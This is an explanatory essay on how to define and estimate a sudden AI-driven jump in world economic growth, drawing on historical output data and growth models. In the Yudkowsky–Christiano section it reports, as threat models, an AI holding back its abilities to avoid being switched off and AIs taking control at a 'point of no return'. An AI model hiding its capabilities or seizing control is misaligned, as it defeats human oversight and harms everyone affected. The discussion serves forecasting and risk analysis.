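# A sudden jump in economic growth from advanced AI: how large, how long, when, how likely, and how to defend the estimates

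## Growth rates, doubling times and what would count as a jump

Economists measure the world's economic growth by the yearly increase in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP has lately grown by 3 to 4% a year, which doubles it about once a generation. For most of the past ten thousand years, it took many centuries to double. Growth rose to the modern pace with the Industrial Revolution.

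Some economists and forecasters think advanced AI could cause another change of this kind, after which output would double every few years, every few months, or even faster. Advanced AI here means AI, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all the work people do at a competitive cost. A system that writes better software than any human would not qualify if it could not fit a boiler, or could do so only at fifty times a plumber's wage.

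Whether such a change would count as *sudden* depends on how the word is defined, and people in this debate have often talked past each other because they were using different definitions. Whether the change is plausible is a separate question that depends on mechanisms and evidence.

### From growth rates to doubling times

If output grows by a fraction g every year, then after T years it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

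T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3% annual growth, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 2.6 years. For very fast growth, it is easier to start with the doubling time and calculate the annual growth from it. An economy that doubles every month doubles twelve times in a year, so its output grows by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
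|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| about 409,500% | 1 month | a number with 37 digits |

Nobody thinks monthly doubling could go on for ten years, as in the last entry, so any claim about a very short doubling time needs to include how long that pace would last.

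The speed-up factor between two periods is the old doubling time divided by the new one. If annual growth rises from 3% to 30%, the doubling time falls from 23 years to 2.6, a speed-up factor of about 9. The factor is slightly less than 10 because of compounding.

### A higher level, a higher rate, and a rate that keeps rising

Suppose a new technology makes every firm 10% more productive and then stops improving. Output rises by 10%, growth returns to 3%, and fifty years later the world is still 10% richer than it would have been. If growth instead rises from 3% to 6% and stays there, output after fifty years is about four times what it would have been, and the gap is still widening.

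These two are hard to tell apart early on. If firms take five years to adopt the 10% improvement, growth will be about two percentage points above normal for those five years. A forecaster in the third year cannot know from output alone whether the extra growth will last.

Hyperbolic growth is stranger. Here the growth rate rises with the level of output, as in the equation

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output and a and b are positive constants. The growth rate is then aY^b, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. With b = 1 and a starting rate of 3%, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, the one after that 4.2. These intervals add up to a finite total, 33.3 years, and at that date the formula gives infinite output. No real economy could follow the curve to its end. People who use it take it as a description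 of some stretch of history, and they expect something (land, energy, the speed of construction) to break the pattern before the formula does.

### Four places to draw the line

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the history of world output as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, put the doubling time of output at roughly 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial era. He was struck by how short the transitions were compared with the modes. Farming took over within a few millennia and industry within a few centuries, in each case much less than one doubling time of the previous mode.

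A growth jump here means a move to a growth rate many times higher, completed in less than one doubling time of the old growth mode. The transition period runs from the first clear departure from the old rate to the arrival at the new one. Economists disagree about whether history really falls into growth modes, but the definition doesn't depend on the answer. The time limit is longer when the old growth rate is lower. At today's pace it is roughly 15 to 25 years, so a transition that took half a working life would still qualify.

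In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. He asked whether this would happen by 2100, so it didn't matter whether growth reached 30% within a year or rose by half a percentage point annually for decades. An argument for explosive growth in this sense therefore doesn't establish that there will be a jump, though readers of the literature often assume it does.

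*Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), proposes a test for how abrupt takeoff is. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from AI that matters somewhat to AI that transforms everything. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and similarly an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. In growth rates, a slow takeoff means that output grows by an average of about 19% a year for four years before it first grows by 100% in one year.

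Hyperbolic growth can count as either slow or fast takeoff, depending on b. In the equation above, the doubling just before the first one-year doubling lasts 2^b years. If b is 2 or less, that doubling takes at most four years and takeoff counts as slow. If b is above 2, it takes more than four years and takeoff counts as fast, even though the growth path has no break.

The research group AI Impacts used a more general measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a set of 21 case studies looking for leaps in past technologies. The group defined a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measured it by how many years early the progress arrived. Progress that arrives between 10 and 100 years early in a single jump is a moderate discontinuity, and 100 years or more is a large one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*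 gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That increase of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the development came 95 years early.

### The definitions on the same cases

Three test cases show how far apart these lines are. In the first, China's output grew by roughly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978. The second is a one-time gain of 10% in world output, which is the level effect described earlier. In the third, world growth climbs smoothly from 3% to 6% to 12% to 24% a year over forty years, so the growth rate doubles about every 13 years.

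*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides the arithmetic for a fourth case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year while human output grows by 3%, a figure added here for illustration.

| Case | Growth jump? | Above 30% a year? | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling? | Years ahead of trend |
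|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, about 10% for three decades | No; speed-up factor of 3 | No | No verdict; neither doubling occurs | About 2 in any single year |
| One-time 10% gain | No; the old rate returns | No; one year at 13% | No verdict; neither doubling occurs | About 3 |
| 3% to 24% over forty years | No; speed-up factor of 7, and too slow | No, though close | Yes, so slow | Almost none, or 88, or over 1,400 |
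| AI output triples yearly | Yes, if the new rate lasts | Yes | Yes, narrowly, so slow | Under 1, or about 23 in the last year |

China's boom was fast by any everyday standard, with output doubling every seven years and rising about 17-fold. Development economists would also class it as a growth acceleration, which they define as a rise in the growth rate of two percentage points sustained for eight years. But growth stayed far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years, and much of it was catch-up, as firms adopted machines and methods that richer countries already had. A country that is catching up can grow faster than the world for decades without the technological frontier advancing any faster, so China is a poor precedent for a global jump.

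The one-time gain is small by every standard, but only because the world economy already grows quickly. When a jump is measured in years of earlier progress, the same gain counts for more if earlier growth was slower. At 3% a year, an instant gain of 10% equals 3.2 years of ordinary progress. In the farming era, when the economy doubled every 900 years, it would have equaled about 124 years, a large discontinuity by the AI Impacts thresholds.

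In the forty-year climb, output ends up about 44 times as large as it began, compared with 3.3 times under steady 3% growth. That would be an enormous upheaval, but it would not count as sudden under any of the first three definitions. The transition takes forty years, longer than the old doubling time of 23 years. Growth peaks at 24%, and if it kept accelerating at the same pace, it would pass 30% about four years later and become explosive in Davidson's sense without ever having been sudden. The first four-year doubling finishes around year 37, and output never comes close to doubling in a single year during the climb.

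Under the fourth definition, whether the growth counts as a jump depends on the baseline. If each year is compared with the year before, no progress arrives early. If only the start and end are compared, using the original 3% exponential trend, the world has made 128 years of progress in 40, which puts it 88 years ahead. Against a straight-line trend that adds 3% of the *initial* output every year, the same growth amounts to over 1,400 years of progress. AI Impacts left room for judgement here, since its researchers chose between linear and exponential trends and sometimes restarted the trend where it had steepened.

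That choice matters for judging gains of a percentage point or two, though it makes little difference to a claim about 30%. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity grows by constant amounts, rather than by the constant percentages that standard growth theory assumes. Their measure is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If they are right, the natural no-jump forecast is that productivity's percentage growth rate slowly falls, so even a constant rate would be a small acceleration.

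A slow takeoff need not take several decades, and it can still be a growth jump. In the tripling case, where AI output triples each year, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before it first doubles within a year, and by just over 100% in the next year. Output rises 2.2-fold over those four years, so takeoff only just counts as slow by Christiano's test. It would be fast if AI output grew much faster than threefold a year. But going from near-normal growth to annual doubling in five years, with a speed-up factor of about 23, is a growth jump by any reasonable reading.

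### Whether output would register the event

All these definitions assume that the important effects of AI will show up in output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks they may not. In an online discussion of the four-year test (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. Growth would then never reach 3,000% a year, because there would be no economy left to measure. He was willing to predict that, if an AI's conversion of the solar system counted as output, no four-year doubling would come before it.

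He had two kinds of reason, the first of which concerns institutions. He said that designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it then takes years, and that much the same holds for aircraft, medical devices and houses. On this view, better AI would face the same delays, and GWP would stay on its old trend until some AI no longer needed anyone's permission. He could imagine a company developing the technology for a true self-driving car, and the world ending a few years before the approval was due.

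His other reason is that a small change can cross a threshold and have a large effect. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows if it is 1.001. Similarly, an earlier AI might share 95% of its successor's design but have far less than 10% of its effect, just as no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that an AI has reason to hold back if it expects people to switch it off once they know its abilities, and growth would look unremarkable while it did so.

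Christiano answered that earlier systems will have done practically the same things as the decisive system, but more slowly. If one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, another could have done so in a month, years before, and the explosion would have started with that one. He also doubted that regulation could hold down the whole world economy. Factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment leave plenty of room for growth, and he thought it improbable that every jurisdiction would refuse them. He conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot, and then one day become willing.

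So part of this disagreement is about governments and has little to do with AI. A regulator who keeps AI out of medicine and housing could turn a slow takeoff into a fast one by Christiano's test, with no change in the technology. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests a separate term for that world, in which people have very strong AI tools that are not making everybody rich. The two men looked for a bet and got as far as a year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe, though Yudkowsky could not have collected until the world ended. Christiano thought such a year very likely. Yudkowsky thought it hard to get but consistent with his model, and he agreed that, if clearly due to AI, it would look like the start of the scenario Christiano expected.

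Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that everyone dies within seconds. He argues that forecasters of AI risk should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. Some set of AI capabilities will speed up growth after some delay, and another set will bring about the point of no return after another delay, so there is no obvious reason for the two dates to coincide. Speeding up the whole economy means replacing millions of workers at less than their wages, then designing products, building factories and displacing incumbents, but steering a government might take a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run.

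His precedent is European colonialism, in which someone tracking GWP for three centuries could have missed the conquest of much of the planet. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850.

He would rather judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether there are small failures to learn from, how varied the AI systems are, how alarmed people are, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has become. Takeoff can be gradual by these measures but sudden in output, or the reverse. Weaker AI may be profitable and alarming for years while slow deployment keeps it from affecting GWP, whose growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. Or a government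 project may build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy. The four-year doubling would still happen, but only after the outcome was settled.

Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and allows that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. They still convincingly support the narrower claim that GWP is a poor warning sign, since someone who waits for 10% growth before worrying about AI may wait too long. GWP remains a suitable measure for forecasting how fast the world economy will grow, because output is the quantity being forecast. But his objections show that any estimate of a growth jump assumes that the economy survives, and that a low probability of a jump is no reason to worry less about AI.

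### New goods, free goods, and what GWP still measures

Real output is also hard to measure when goods are new or free. Statisticians estimate it by adding up spending and dividing by a price index, which compares what the same goods cost in two years. A new good has no earlier price to compare, and if it is free, it has no current price either. A free chatbot that gives good medical advice therefore adds little to GWP beyond what its maker earns and invests. If patients then spend less on doctors, measured output can fall.

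Growth is even harder to measure when progress is very uneven, because the result can depend heavily on the formula used. Suppose an economy spends half its money on software and half on housing, and AI makes software cheaper while total spending stays the same. If software becomes ten times cheaper, measured output rises 1.8-fold with a price index that holds the original quantities fixed, and 3.2-fold with one that holds the spending shares fixed. If software becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the increases are 2-fold and 100-fold. National statisticians mostly update their weights as spending shifts, and people tend to spend a shrinking share of their income on things that have become nearly free, so the official figure would probably be towards the low end.

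Measurement error weakens the idea of a growth jump less than one might fear, because the claimed jumps are so large. Suppose statisticians miss two percentage points of growth every year, reporting 3% when the true rate is 5%. The economy then doubles in 14 years instead of 23. That error would matter a great deal to anyone comparing 1990 with 2020, but it is too small for anyone to confuse 3% growth with 30%, let alone with monthly doubling.

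GWP is best at measuring the things a jump would need in large quantities. Power stations, mines, factories, vehicles and buildings all have market prices, and tonnes and kilowatt-hours provide a check on the money figures. If growth reached 100% a year while electricity use and construction stayed flat, the price index would be suspect, but not if all three surged together. Output also covers every industry in one unit. Yudkowsky and Christiano found no substitute for it. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be, and Christiano treated monetary value as the only general way to tell whether something is a big deal that people care about. Apart from population, no other series goes back far enough to include the earlier jumps.

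Recovery from a slump can look like a jump in growth, and measuring from the previous peak avoids this. Yudkowsky wanted the 10% bet to exclude growth on paper after a pandemic year. Kokotajlo met the same problem on a longer timescale when he checked past GWP for doublings that came without a slower doubling first. The three centuries after 1300 almost qualified, because output doubled in them after not doubling in the previous 1,200 years. But output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

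## Separate growth eras or one accelerating curve: what the historical record shows

Hanson reads the long record of world output as a series of separate growth modes. Others think growth has been speeding up all along as the world economy got bigger, and that the farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on a single hyperbolic curve. Both sides use much the same figures, most of which are guesses.

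### Output before anyone measured it

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated gross world product (GWP) for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at shorter intervals after that. For earlier dates and the gaps between his estimates, researchers estimate GWP from population. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so output was roughly the number of people times a subsistence income, which Maddison put at $400 a year in 1990 prices. A population of four million in 10,000 BCE therefore gives a GWP of $1.6 billion.

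In 1998, the economist J. Bradford De Long produced a series of income estimates going back to one million BCE, aiming to improve on the assumption of a flat $400 per person. He started from Malthus's argument that when food limits population, better-fed populations grow faster. If so, income can be estimated from population growth. In figures from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, De Long found that each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this slope to estimates of ancient population growth to get income per person, then multiplied by population to get total income.

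Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that the slope comes from an era when the world was escaping the Malthusian trap, while De Long applied it to an era when the world was still caught in that trap. Figures that Maddison published later allow a check on De Long's method, and they put most of the growth in the opposite period, though the amounts are small. By De Long's method, income per person rose from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000 and $512 in 1500. In Maddison's figures, it fell from $467 to $453 and then rose to $566 over the same periods.

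De Long also thought that ordinary price indices miss the gains from new and better goods, so he added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. Roodman leaves this adjustment out, because goods improved between 800 and 1800 too and nobody can say by how much. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. He acknowledges that this makes income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, when historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe got richer.

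So estimates of GWP before 1800 are mostly derived from population figures, which are weak. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the usual source, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but they are not fully independent, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. A database that climate modellers use gives the likely error as ±25% in 1700, ±75% in 1 CE and ±100% in 10,000 BCE.

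If early population estimates can be off by 75%, they are too imprecise to settle whether growth came in separate eras or along one accelerating curve. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had about 170 million people in 1 CE and 610 million in 1700. With an error of up to 75% in the first figure, the true population in 1 CE could have been between 43 million and 298 million. Population would then have grown between twofold and fourteenfold by 1700, with a doubling time between 440 and 1,600 years.

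The evidence for the hunting era is even thinner. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures, which came from a single 1960 article, with estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That fiftyfold rise over 1.25 million years implies a doubling every 221,000 years, almost exactly the hunting-era rate his fits produced. But the half-million figure comes from a 1984 paper that multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. Roodman noticed that the product is 9.65 million, and the paper's author, when asked, readily assumed that he had made a mistake. If the larger number were right, the population would have fallen by more than half before farming began.

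### Four exponentials, or three with softer joints

Hanson had 54 data points running from two million BCE to 2000, and he measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. He first tried adding exponentials together:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + c₃·2^(t/T₃) + c₄·2^(t/T₄)

Each T is a doubling time, and each c sets the starting size of its term. The fastest-growing term starts out very small and ends up much larger than the rest. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola he could find, which reached infinity in 2004.

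One of the four terms bothered him. It had a doubling time of 58 years and matched no era that historians recognise. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows, yet dropping it made the fit visibly worse. He therefore replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use to describe how well one input substitutes for another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

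x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how sharp the transition is. When a equals 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is very large, C equals whichever of the two is bigger, and growth switches instantly from the old rate to the new. As a falls towards zero, the transition gets slower. Three modes joined this way have eight free parameters, the same number as four modes added together, and they fit slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%.

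| Mode | Doubling time, four terms added | Became the largest term | Doubling time, three modes joined | Overtook the old mode | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

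The two versions agree about hunting and farming, but their doubling times for industry differ by a factor of more than two. The reason lies in the joining formula. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weight on the new one is y^a / (x^a + y^a). The ratio of the two weights, (y/x)^a, itself grows exponentially, at a rate of a times the difference between the two growth rates. It follows that the new mode's weight goes from 10% to 90% in

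ln 81 / [a × (new rate − old rate)]

where the rates are ln 2 divided by the doubling times. For farming this comes to about 2,400 years. For industry it is about 430 years, running roughly from 1806 to 2234. On this fit the world in 2000 was therefore less than halfway through the change. The new mode's weight was about 45%, and output should have been doubling every 14 years, close to the 15 of the four-term version. The 6.3 years is a rate the world has never seen, and would reach only when the transition was complete.

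The shifts to farming and to industry both meet the definition of a growth jump. The shift to farming took about a hundredth of the previous doubling time of 224,000 years. The shift to industry qualifies by a smaller margin, since it took about half of the farming era's doubling time of 909 years.

Hanson interpreted the values of *a* in economic terms. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting quickly (*a* above 1). Industry and farming helped each other, since better ploughs freed workers for factories and factories made better ploughs, so the change was gradual (*a* below 1). It would be a mistake to treat *x* and *y* as actual sectors, though, because with *a* at 0.094 the formula makes the whole economy about 1,600 times as large as either part when the two are equal.

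He also tested what his models would have forecast in 1900 by fitting them only to data up to that year. The four-term version gave a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, and the three-mode version gave 22-fold. The rise in his data was 37-fold. The three-mode version estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly, at 6.4 years, but dated the crossover to about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such fits estimate growth rates better than dates.

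The forecast of a 35-fold rise is impressively close to the recorded 37-fold rise, but the recorded figure partly reflects De Long's extra quadrupling. If that quadrupling is spread evenly over 1800 to 2000, it doubles the twentieth-century rise, which would otherwise be nearer 18-fold. The adjustment also raised growth before 1900, so the forecasts would have been different without it, and nobody knows how well the method would have done on unadjusted figures.

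Growth since 2000 provides another test. The four-term fit implies that output rose about 2.4-fold from 2000 to 2019, and the three-mode fit implies about 2.7-fold. Output actually doubled, or rose about 2.3-fold after allowing for new goods at De Long's rate. The four-term fit has therefore held up fairly well, but the acceleration built into the three-mode fit has not appeared.

All these figures come from the May 2000 text. Hanson's December 2000 revision keeps both models and, in its abstract, the same account of the two transitions, but it shortens the next mode's doubling time from weeks to days and says that history only "weakly suggests" such a mode. Its closing summary is also more tentative, saying that the world economy "could see" a dramatic change within a century, where the May text said "will likely see."

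Hanson suggests that growth might come in steps because some ways of growing need a minimum scale, density or level of technology, so they are impossible until the economy is big enough. A new mode would then exist in small quantities long before it showed up in the totals. He found a candidate in science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output at that time took about a century to double. Roodman still thinks the model has too little theory behind it. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that the seeds of every economic revolution, including future ones, were already present two million years ago.

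### One curve that keeps steepening

The equation for hyperbolic growth, dY/dt = aY^(1+b), has an exact solution (this a has nothing to do with Hanson's):

Y(t) = [ab(t* − t)]^(−1/b)

where t* is the date at which the bracket reaches zero and Y becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 1 / [b(t* − t)], so it depends only on b and on the number of years left. An economy with b = 0.5 that is growing by 1% a year has 200 years to go. When it is growing by 10%, it has 20.

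In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to two thousand years of world population. Their formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

which reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was evidently a joke, but the fit was serious, and it lasted longer than it deserved to. In 1990 the formula gave 5.0 billion people and the world had 5.3 billion. By 2020 it gave 27 billion against an actual 7.8 billion. In October 2026, with five weeks left, the world has a little over eight billion people. The growth rate of population had peaked at 2.1% back in 1968 and has since fallen by half, so the number of people stayed near the curve for more than twenty years after the process behind it had stopped accelerating.

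Michael Kremer supplied an economic mechanism in 1993. Suppose that every person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to population. Suppose also that the world is Malthusian, so that any gain in output feeds more people and income per person stays put. Write output as A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Constant income per person requires A·P^(α−1) to be constant, which means that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate cP, then

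growth rate of P = cP / (1 − α)

and population follows a hyperbola with b = 1. Using population figures over a million years, Kremer estimated b at 1.22.

The hyperbolic model offers a reason for growth to speed up, which a sum of exponentials does not. New ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. The same mechanism explains why the acceleration would stop. Once richer families have fewer children, extra output no longer leads to extra people, which breaks the loop. This happened across most of the world in the twentieth century.

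AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies the same approach to De Long's output series. Each time the world economy doubled, the absolute yearly increase in output rose by a factor of 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2 under exponential growth. That corresponds to a b of 0.5 to 0.75. But the date at which output would reach infinity varies a good deal with the period used, whereas a single clean curve would give the same date for every period. Growth from 0 to 500 CE implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the later twentieth century.

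### Adding chance to the curve

Real history has plagues and lucky inventions in it, and a shock in one century changes the starting point for the next. Roodman built this into the equation. In rough terms, his model is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

where B plays the part of b, s measures how productively the world reinvests its output, and δ is a small constant drift, which came out negative. New shocks arrive at every instant and feed into all later growth. Fitted to GWP since 10,000 BCE, B came out at 0.55, give or take 0.05, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The path of actual output runs mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. Those histories vary enormously. In one, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE.

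Starting from output in 2019, practically every simulated path reaches infinity, the median one in 2047. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, and he reads this result as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters at very high growth rates, such as the time it takes to adopt an innovation or the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

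To test whether bad early data could be driving the result, he scaled all the old figures up and then all of them down, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, which suggests that errors all in one direction would not change the result much. The test is less informative about the errors that matter most here, those that change the estimated timing of growth. For example, the figure for 5000 BCE might be too high and the one for 1 CE too low.

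Roodman's model cannot account for both a million years of almost no growth and the few thousand years of takeoff that followed. When he started it in one million BCE, about 98% of simulated histories never took off. The model also underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he fitted it to data up to 1700 and projected output for 1820. Actual output landed at the 95th percentile of the projections. Output in 1870 and 1913, the next two data points, was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time with all the earlier data. Three such results in a row are hard to attribute to chance.

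Since about 1960 the formula has instead overestimated growth. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left until 2047, it implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but growth averaged 3.7% over the previous two decades. Davidson estimates that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign that the rate is increasing.

Kremer's broken loop would account for much of this slowdown. Roodman adds that the steadiness itself is odd. Standard growth models produce a constant rate only by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed pace for reasons outside the model. If all the inputs depend on output, constant growth almost never occurs. Population growth has not been steady even in the United States, the country that looks most like a steady-growth economy. It fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising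 by about 1.7% a year. The last century could be a pause in the acceleration or the end of it, and sixty years of data are not enough to tell which.

### Was there acceleration within the farming era?

The two readings differ most clearly on the period between the farming and industrial revolutions. If history consists of separate eras, growth should have been about as fast in 3000 BCE as in 1000 CE, whereas a single accelerating curve implies that growth sped up throughout the period.

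In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examined what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures up to 1700 and found that the parameter b, which is zero for exponential growth, was between about −0.2 and 0.5. The figures therefore do not show that growth was speeding up before industrialization. Garfinkel did not rely on this result because he considers the figures too unreliable to show much either way. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

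Roodman replied that Garfinkel had used the wrong threshold. A growth rate proportional to size means b = 1, but any b above zero makes the curve accelerate to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. The reply is fair but limited, because Garfinkel's interval for b includes zero as well as 0.5.

Christiano, who favours a single noisy curve, answered with a simpler comparison. Output rose about fivefold between 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that pace from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. The usual estimates imply a rise of only about fiftyfold, so growth must have accelerated at some point. But as he acknowledged, this depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE. If output merely doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is close to fifty. A doubling is well within the margin of error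 for ancient population estimates. The calculation also starts before farming was widespread, so part of the acceleration could be the farming revolution, which nobody disputes.

Archaeology may offer independent evidence. Archaeologists estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and some of this work shows distinct surges in different regions, apparently when intensive farming began there. Garfinkel took these surges as support for separate eras. Christiano suspected that researchers had placed the start of "intensive" farming wherever population took off. Garfinkel himself saw about a one-in-three chance that such evidence is uninformative on the question.

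His case rests at least as much on how different the eras were. Nomads can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscle, could send goods and news no faster than a horse or a sailing ship, and had almost no organised research. Such economies plausibly had lower maximum growth rates than ours. Christiano thought a long list of differences weakens the argument, because causes that changed independently would have raised growth gradually, and a sudden break would require them to have changed together.

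The economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution suggests how one change might have led to the next. Trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. This doesn't explain why world output had already grown quickly from 1500 to 1800, when coal mattered little. Garfinkel thinks much of that earlier growth came from the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes, a one-off boost that obscures the underlying trend.

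### Britain before the factories

If any country shows a break in growth, Britain should, and its records are unusually good. The forecaster Ege Erdil has argued with Christiano about whether Britain shows one. Erdil held that industrialization was a new phase of growth. He argued that British and American income per person had grown at a roughly constant pace for two centuries, which would be a coincidence if growth followed a hyperbola. He also thought Kremer's theory doesn't explain why industrialization began in Britain and the Netherlands when China, India and even France had more people.

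Christiano disputed that the growth rate was constant. British income per person was about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it doubled in the first century and grew fivefold in the second. The growth rate therefore roughly doubled, whereas a hyperbolic curve would have required it to quadruple. Christiano conceded that growth since 1960 has continued to fit the curve poorly.

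He then cited estimates that total British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2% a year from 1781 to the early 1900s. Neither rate fits a sharp break well. Growth of 0.6% means a doubling every 116 years, about eight times as fast as Hanson's farming mode, and it was under way three centuries before the steam-powered factory. Some of it was recovery after the Black Death, but Christiano thought that growth was fast even measured from the earlier peak. After 1781, growth was nearer 1% at the start and passed 3% only later in the twentieth century. Britain never grew at anything like the 12% a year that Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time implies, though it should have if industry had been a fast mode that started there fully formed and then spread.

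Erdil replied that Hanson's 12% comes from combining countries that industrialised at different times into one world total. He argued that latecomers grew quickly because they were catching up, so the normal industrial rate is about 3%. He dated Britain's transition from the early seventeenth century to the end of the Napoleonic Wars. But he accepted that the British output figures count against a sharp change of phase, and he found the picture less clear than he had supposed.

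To settle the matter, Christiano proposed fitting both kinds of model to the data available at the start of each century, forecasting the next hundred years, and comparing the scores. He expected the exponentials to lose, because eight parameters can fit almost any past without helping much to predict the future. He also guessed that if exponentials were fitted to random histories generated by Roodman's model, those histories would seem to divide into eras about as neatly as real history does. Neither man had run these tests. Erdil allowed that the hyperbola might win on the average century, but doubted that it would be good at estimating the chance of a sudden surge, which is what matters for predicting a growth jump. There are at most two past surges to score it on, and the data for one of them are largely guesswork.

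### What the two readings imply for another jump

A perfectly smooth accelerating curve does not fit this evidence, because growth was too fast for it from 1820 to 1913 and has been too slow since 1960. Eras of constant growth separated by clean breaks do not fit either, at least for Britain. The record could still reflect a noisy curve or eras with long, gradual transitions, and world totals are not enough to tell which. Growth rates within the farming era would be, but estimates of ancient population are too inaccurate to show them. Better regional archaeology might eventually provide those rates.

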